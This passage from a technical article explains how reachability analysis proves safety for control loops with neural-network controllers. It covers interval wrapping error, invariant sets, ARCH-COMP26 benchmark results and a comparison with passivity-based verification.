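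Jafarpour and colleagues prove that for ReLU networks the local boxes lie inside the hybrid ones, which lie inside the global ones. They tested the method on a vehicle with four states and a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The hybrid boxes were almost as small as the local ones and took about as long to compute as the much larger global ones.

Better network bounds can't remove the error that comes from using boxes. Consider a loop that spirals inward:

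ẋ₁ = −0.1x₁ − x₂,  ẋ₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂.

After 5 seconds, every state is at 61 percent of its original distance from the origin. But on the face x₁ = r of a box with half-width r, the outward velocity can reach 0.9r, so the box grows about 90-fold over those 5 seconds. This calculation uses exact bounds, and according to *Efficient Interaction-Aware Interval Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Loops* (2023), no other embedding system gives smaller boxes.

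One remedy is to split the starting set and follow each piece separately. Halving every axis produces 4 boxes for a system with two states but 4,096 for one with twelve. Another remedy is to use more flexible shapes, such as polynomial zonotopes, which are images of a box under a polynomial map. Tools usually obtain the polynomials from Taylor series, which are accurate near one point but can fail on wide sets. For 1/(1 + 25x²) between −1 and 1, Xie and Alanwar report that a Taylor enclosure of degree 10 is 30 million times wider than the true range. A Chebyshev polynomial of the same degree, fitted to the whole interval, gives an enclosure 1.3 times as wide as the true range.

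Errors also shrink if the tool tracks how states at different times depend on each other. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, put all time steps into one graph and split states or neurons where the bounds are too loose. They still call scalability the central obstacle.

### What a finite-time proof covers

A typical specification has two parts. The avoid property holds if no trajectory from the starting set enters an unsafe set at any step up to a time T. The reach property holds if every trajectory enters a goal set at some step up to T. In Akinwande and colleagues' definition, a trajectory may leave the goal set afterwards.

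Neither property implies asymptotic stability. The loop x(k+1) = 1.01x(k) is unstable, yet from any start between −0.1 and 0.1 it stays between −1 and 1 for 231 steps. A proof that it stays within those bounds for 200 steps would be correct but would not show that the loop is unstable. In Cui and colleagues' vehicle platoon, the instability of the ordinary network also appeared only late.

One can also compute backward from the unsafe set to find all the states that lead into it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) recommends forward sets for checking one worst-case starting set, and backward sets for finding the states from which safety is guaranteed. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines both directions to reduce computation.

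### How the guarantee can outlast the computation

If some enclosure X̂(k) lies inside the starting set, the same argument applies again from step k, so all future states stay in the union of X̂(0), …, X̂(k−1). In the scalar example one step is enough, because 0.660 is less than 1. The separate intervals never give this proof because they keep growing.

A set is forward invariant if trajectories that start in it never leave. Invariance alone does not prove convergence. For example, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant under x(k+1) = −x(k), but trajectories from nonzero states alternate in sign and never converge. Convergence follows if the enclosures of the reachable sets shrink to a point.

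*Forward Invariance in Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Harapanahalli, Jafarpour and Coogan, 2023) uses the embedding system to obtain such results in continuous time. A box is invariant if none of its faces can move outward, and checking this takes one evaluation of the embedding system. Simulating the embedding system from that box produces nested invariant boxes that shrink towards a final box, which attracts every trajectory that starts in the first. With persistent disturbances, the final box usually has some width, so the state approaches a small neighbourhood instead of a point.

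They applied this to two vehicles with eight states in total. The leader's network had two hidden layers of 100 ReLUs, and a conventional controller steered the follower. Verifying the first set took 0.38 seconds, and computing 93 nested sets took 40 seconds. The first set was small, reaching at most 0.06 from the equilibrium in the leader's positions and velocities.

These sets were tilted boxes, produced by a linear change of coordinates. Tilting helped because the linearised loop had only real eigenvalues. For the inward spiral above, no parallelogram is invariant, although every disk around the origin is. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, therefore train an invertible network that bends the state space until a box in the new coordinates looks invariant. α,β-CROWN then checks that one step maps the box into itself. The method found invariant sets for all 45 test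 systems without changing their controllers. A baseline adapted from a method for a related problem found none.

A reachable set can also enter a region of attraction that another method has certified. Every trajectory then converges, even though the reachability computation stops. For example, passivity proves that the hanging pendulum converges from all states with energy below 2. A pendulum that starts faster may first go over the top several times. A reachability tool could follow the starting set until friction has brought the energy of every state below 2, and the passivity proof would cover the rest. This fails if any trajectory from the starting set comes to rest exactly upright, because that trajectory never enters the region.

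### Results of the 2026 competition

The annual ARCH-COMP competition compares reachability tools on loops with neural controllers. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives results for four tools on 12 benchmarks, all run on the same server. The networks had at most 1,000 neurons and five hidden layers. The cruise controller had five layers of 20 neurons, the unicycle controller had one hidden layer of 500, and the spacecraft controller had two hidden layers of 256.

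The table gives run times in seconds for successful proofs. A dash means that no result appears for that tool.

| Benchmark | States | Time covered | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 s | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with rotating weight | 4 | 20 s | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 10 s | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 1 s | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
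| Double pendulum | 4 | 1 s | unknown | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 s | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 5 s | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | unknown |
| Navigation, standard training | 4 | 6 s | 411.6 | 134.9 | unknown |
| Navigation, robust training | 4 | 6 s | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Pole on cart | 4 | 10 s | 227.2 (smaller start set) | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | unknown | – | unknown |

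The difficulty of verification depends on the tool and the controller's training, not only on the number of states. CORA, which uses polynomial zonotopes, took 33 seconds for the quadrotor with twelve states. CROWN-Reach split the same starting set into 1,024 boxes and took 58 minutes. JuliaReach succeeded only after the starting set was shrunk to a hundredth of its width in each of six dimensions. For the navigation task, CORA took 412 seconds with a controller trained on single points and 2 seconds with one trained against sets of states.

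For the pole on a cart, the controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof over 10 seconds has to propagate the reachable set through the network 500 times. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that this is why most tools fail. They attribute the docking failures to the nonlinear speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target. The fastest states in the starting set are also within 2 percent of that limit, which leaves little room for error. But CORA's enclosures grew uncontrollably over the 40 seconds, so the specification can't be the only problem.

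CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach also found real violations, each producing one trajectory that breaks the airplane specification and another that breaks the specification for a second double-pendulum controller.

The fourth tool, immrax, uses embedding systems. It verified cruise control in 0.12 seconds but took 33 seconds for the robustly trained navigation controller, longer than any of the other three tools. It models the network as acting continuously instead of at sampling times. The single pendulum violates its specification in that model, but the other three tools proved that the sampled version satisfies it.

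The model of the cart with a rotating weight comes from a 1996 paper on passivity-based control. It would be a natural plant for comparing passivity-based verification with reachability analysis, but the competition tests only reachability tools.

### Comparison with passivity

Reachability can check almost any limit on the state. In the navigation task, the robot has to go around a square obstacle and then be in a goal region at 6 seconds. A storage function limits the state only through the energy, as it did for the pendulum's speed. An energy bound usually can't show that a robot passes an obstacle on the correct side.

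A reachability proof can guarantee that the state gets close to the equilibrium by a deadline, but without an invariant set or a region of attraction, it covers only the time steps analyzed. A passivity proof, combined with detectability, covers all future time but does not bound how long the state takes to get close to the equilibrium.

Reachability also depends more than passivity on the numbers in the plant model. Suppose a pendulum has very little friction and its gravity term is known only to within 10 percent. The passivity proof doesn't change, because gravity cancels from the energy balance. But the frequency of small swings could be anywhere from 0.95 to 1.05 radians per second. After five periods, the fastest and slowest possible pendulums are moving in opposite directions, and the reachable set has to contain both. Time steps add another source of error. Xie and Alanwar point out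 that their certificates concern a discrete model. Covering the real plant at the sampling times requires a bound on the integration error, and covering the times between samples requires a further enclosure.

If the plant changes, the engineer can reuse the network's passivity index, but reachability analysis gives no comparable reusable result. In the embedding method, Jafarpour and colleagues bound the network and the plant separately and can replace CROWN with another verifier. However, each network bound applies to a particular box, whose position depends on how the plant moved in the previous steps. If either the network or the plant changes, the engineer must repeat the computation from the first box that the change affects.
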